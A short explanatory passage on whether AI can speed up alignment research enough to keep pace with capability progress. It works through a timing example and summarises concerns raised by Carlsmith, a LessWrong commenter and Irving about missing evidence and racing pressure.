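Whether the pressure eases depends on what else AI speeds up. Suppose a company has 12 months to do safety work that would take its staff 12 months without AI. AI makes nine months of that work four times as fast, but the other three months are human judgment, which it can't speed up. The work now takes 5.25 months (3 + 9 ÷ 4). If AI also makes progress towards dangerous systems three times as fast, the company has only four months, so its staff are more rushed than before. Carlsmith himself warns that doing this work "frantically" during very rapid AI progress would be extremely dangerous, and that relying on AI to solve the problem could make people complacent.

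A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that developers can measure capabilities by results such as revenue and try again after a failure. Alignment depends on human judgment that may be faulty, and a company might not get a second attempt.

Irving mainly worries that the companies' evidence comes from systems that are not yet superintelligent. He thinks their plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. Some training methods that work for alignment may also be slower and more expensive, perhaps by 2 to 10 times, which a company in a race would struggle to accept. His new organisation, Resolution, plans to use mathematical models and small experiments to study problems that may appear only in stronger systems. If he is right about the missing evidence, a few more weeks of the usual tests would do little to improve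 even a calm reviewer's judgment.
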